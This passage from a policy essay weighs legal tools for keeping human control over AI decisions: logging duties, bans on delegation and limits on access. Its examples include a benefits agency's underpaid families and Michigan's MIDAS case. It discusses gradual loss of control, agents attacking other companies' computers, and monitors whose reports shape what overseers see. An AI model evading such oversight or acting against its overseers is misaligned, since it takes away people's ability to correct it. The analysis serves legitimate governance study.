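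Two steps in the argument directly concern the duties to explain, log and ask permission. First, companies that keep strict human oversight may lose business to companies that don't. A law that binds every competitor removes this disadvantage at home, but not against foreign rivals, and companies will press legislators to relax the law. Second, people stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. An agency may therefore stop training caseworkers before any system can replace them.

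Incident reports would not help much either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event, so there may never be an incident to report.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one treat technology as the main force in history. He argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that counteracts it, such as political conflict and organised resistance. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can decide whether to walk through. Jedlička therefore thinks society is unlikely to slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

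The Michigan case supports Jedlička's view. People whom MIDAS had wrongly accused brought a class action, and the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. But Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance more than he suggests. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that growing economic power would weaken the political and cultural means of resisting. Existing data can't settle which side's predictions are right.

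The Michigan claimants could also see money disappearing from their wages, an advantage the underpaid families lack. A family that has always received 40 euros a month too little doesn't know it has reason to complain until someone tells it. If Jedlička is right that resistance can change the outcome, the law should make such losses visible.

### What imperfect duties still do

Although these duties cannot guarantee that people keep control, their best defence is that they make decisions traceable. A log of the options on each screen would not by itself have restored the hardship option, but it would have let a court or a journalist establish when the option disappeared and who approved the change. The agency's director might have hesitated to remove the option, knowing that the change could be traced. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a record makes someone answer for a decision, but produces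 accountability only if the answer can lead to a correction or a penalty.

An organisation can also learn from carrying out the duties. The 1,000 false alarms that caseworkers refuse each year show the provider where its system goes wrong. If caseworkers write down why they refused, new colleagues can learn from their reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay most attention to how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. That number shows whether objections have any effect, whereas a count of emergency stops could reflect either vigilant staff or a badly run system.

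The defence of these duties fails if they persuade people that an unsafe system is safe. Ben Green raised this objection to rules on human oversight. Publishing the results of pattern reviews reduces that risk, because voters and claimants can then see what people missed even when they approved actions carefully.

### Forbidding delegation

A legislature can avoid much of this loss of control by forbidding people to delegate decisions to AI systems. Crootof and colleagues report that France bans automated decisions in its courts and limits them elsewhere in public administration. A ban keeps people practised at making the decisions themselves, and it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert through hundreds of approvals.

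A law reserving decisions to people would not have helped the underpaid families, because people already made every decision in the agency. The legislature would also have to forbid software from choosing which files caseworkers read. Reading all 100,000 files for half an hour each would take 50,000 hours a year, or about 31 full-time caseworkers at 1,600 hours each. The agency now needs 8,000 hours, or five caseworkers. Paying 26 more salaries may well be worthwhile, because the agency could find many of the 4,000 underpaid families and keep a staff who can do the work themselves.

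Elsewhere a ban could do much more harm. A hospital barred from using software to select urgent scans might treat some patients too late. Inspectors can also only partly verify that a ban is being followed. They can easily see whether an agency has bought a system, but not whether a caseworker has pasted a file into a chatbot on her phone.

### Limiting what a system can reach

Legislators can instead leave the system in use and restrict its access. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that can't safely handle cyclists. A city can keep the car under control by giving it a separate lane, where it never meets cyclists. In the lending case, the equivalent would be an agent that can read an application but has no means of sending a refusal.

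Such limits work as well at 02:13 as at noon, and an inspector can test them by trying to break them. They protect better than approvals against an agent that attacks other companies' computers, because a reviewer who misses even one harmful request may let the attack happen. They do little for the benefits agency. Its system could have done the same harm with permission only to read and rank files, because the harm came from how it influenced what caseworkers saw.

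Access is also different from authority. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), who promote their own architecture for registering agents, point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that technical limits may determine which resources an agent can reach without establishing under whose authority it acts. A lending agent needs access to an applicant's bank transactions to assess her loan. The same access would let it assess her for an insurance product she never asked about.

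An opinion piece on Mondaq advises against using agents for work that is both highly complex and highly consequential unless the business case is compelling. It proposes that other software monitor such agents and report to people, as some AI companies already do, but it offers no data. This recreates the problem in the benefits agency, because the person in charge sees only what the monitoring software reports.

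Part of the remedy is to keep the software but reserve some work for people. The benefits agency could let the system choose cases for four-fifths of its caseworkers' time and let the caseworkers choose the rest. At two hours a case, the 1,600 reserved hours would cover 800 files a year. Even if caseworkers picked these at random from the files the system had passed over, they would find about 33 underpaid families. They would also stay in practice for when the system fails.
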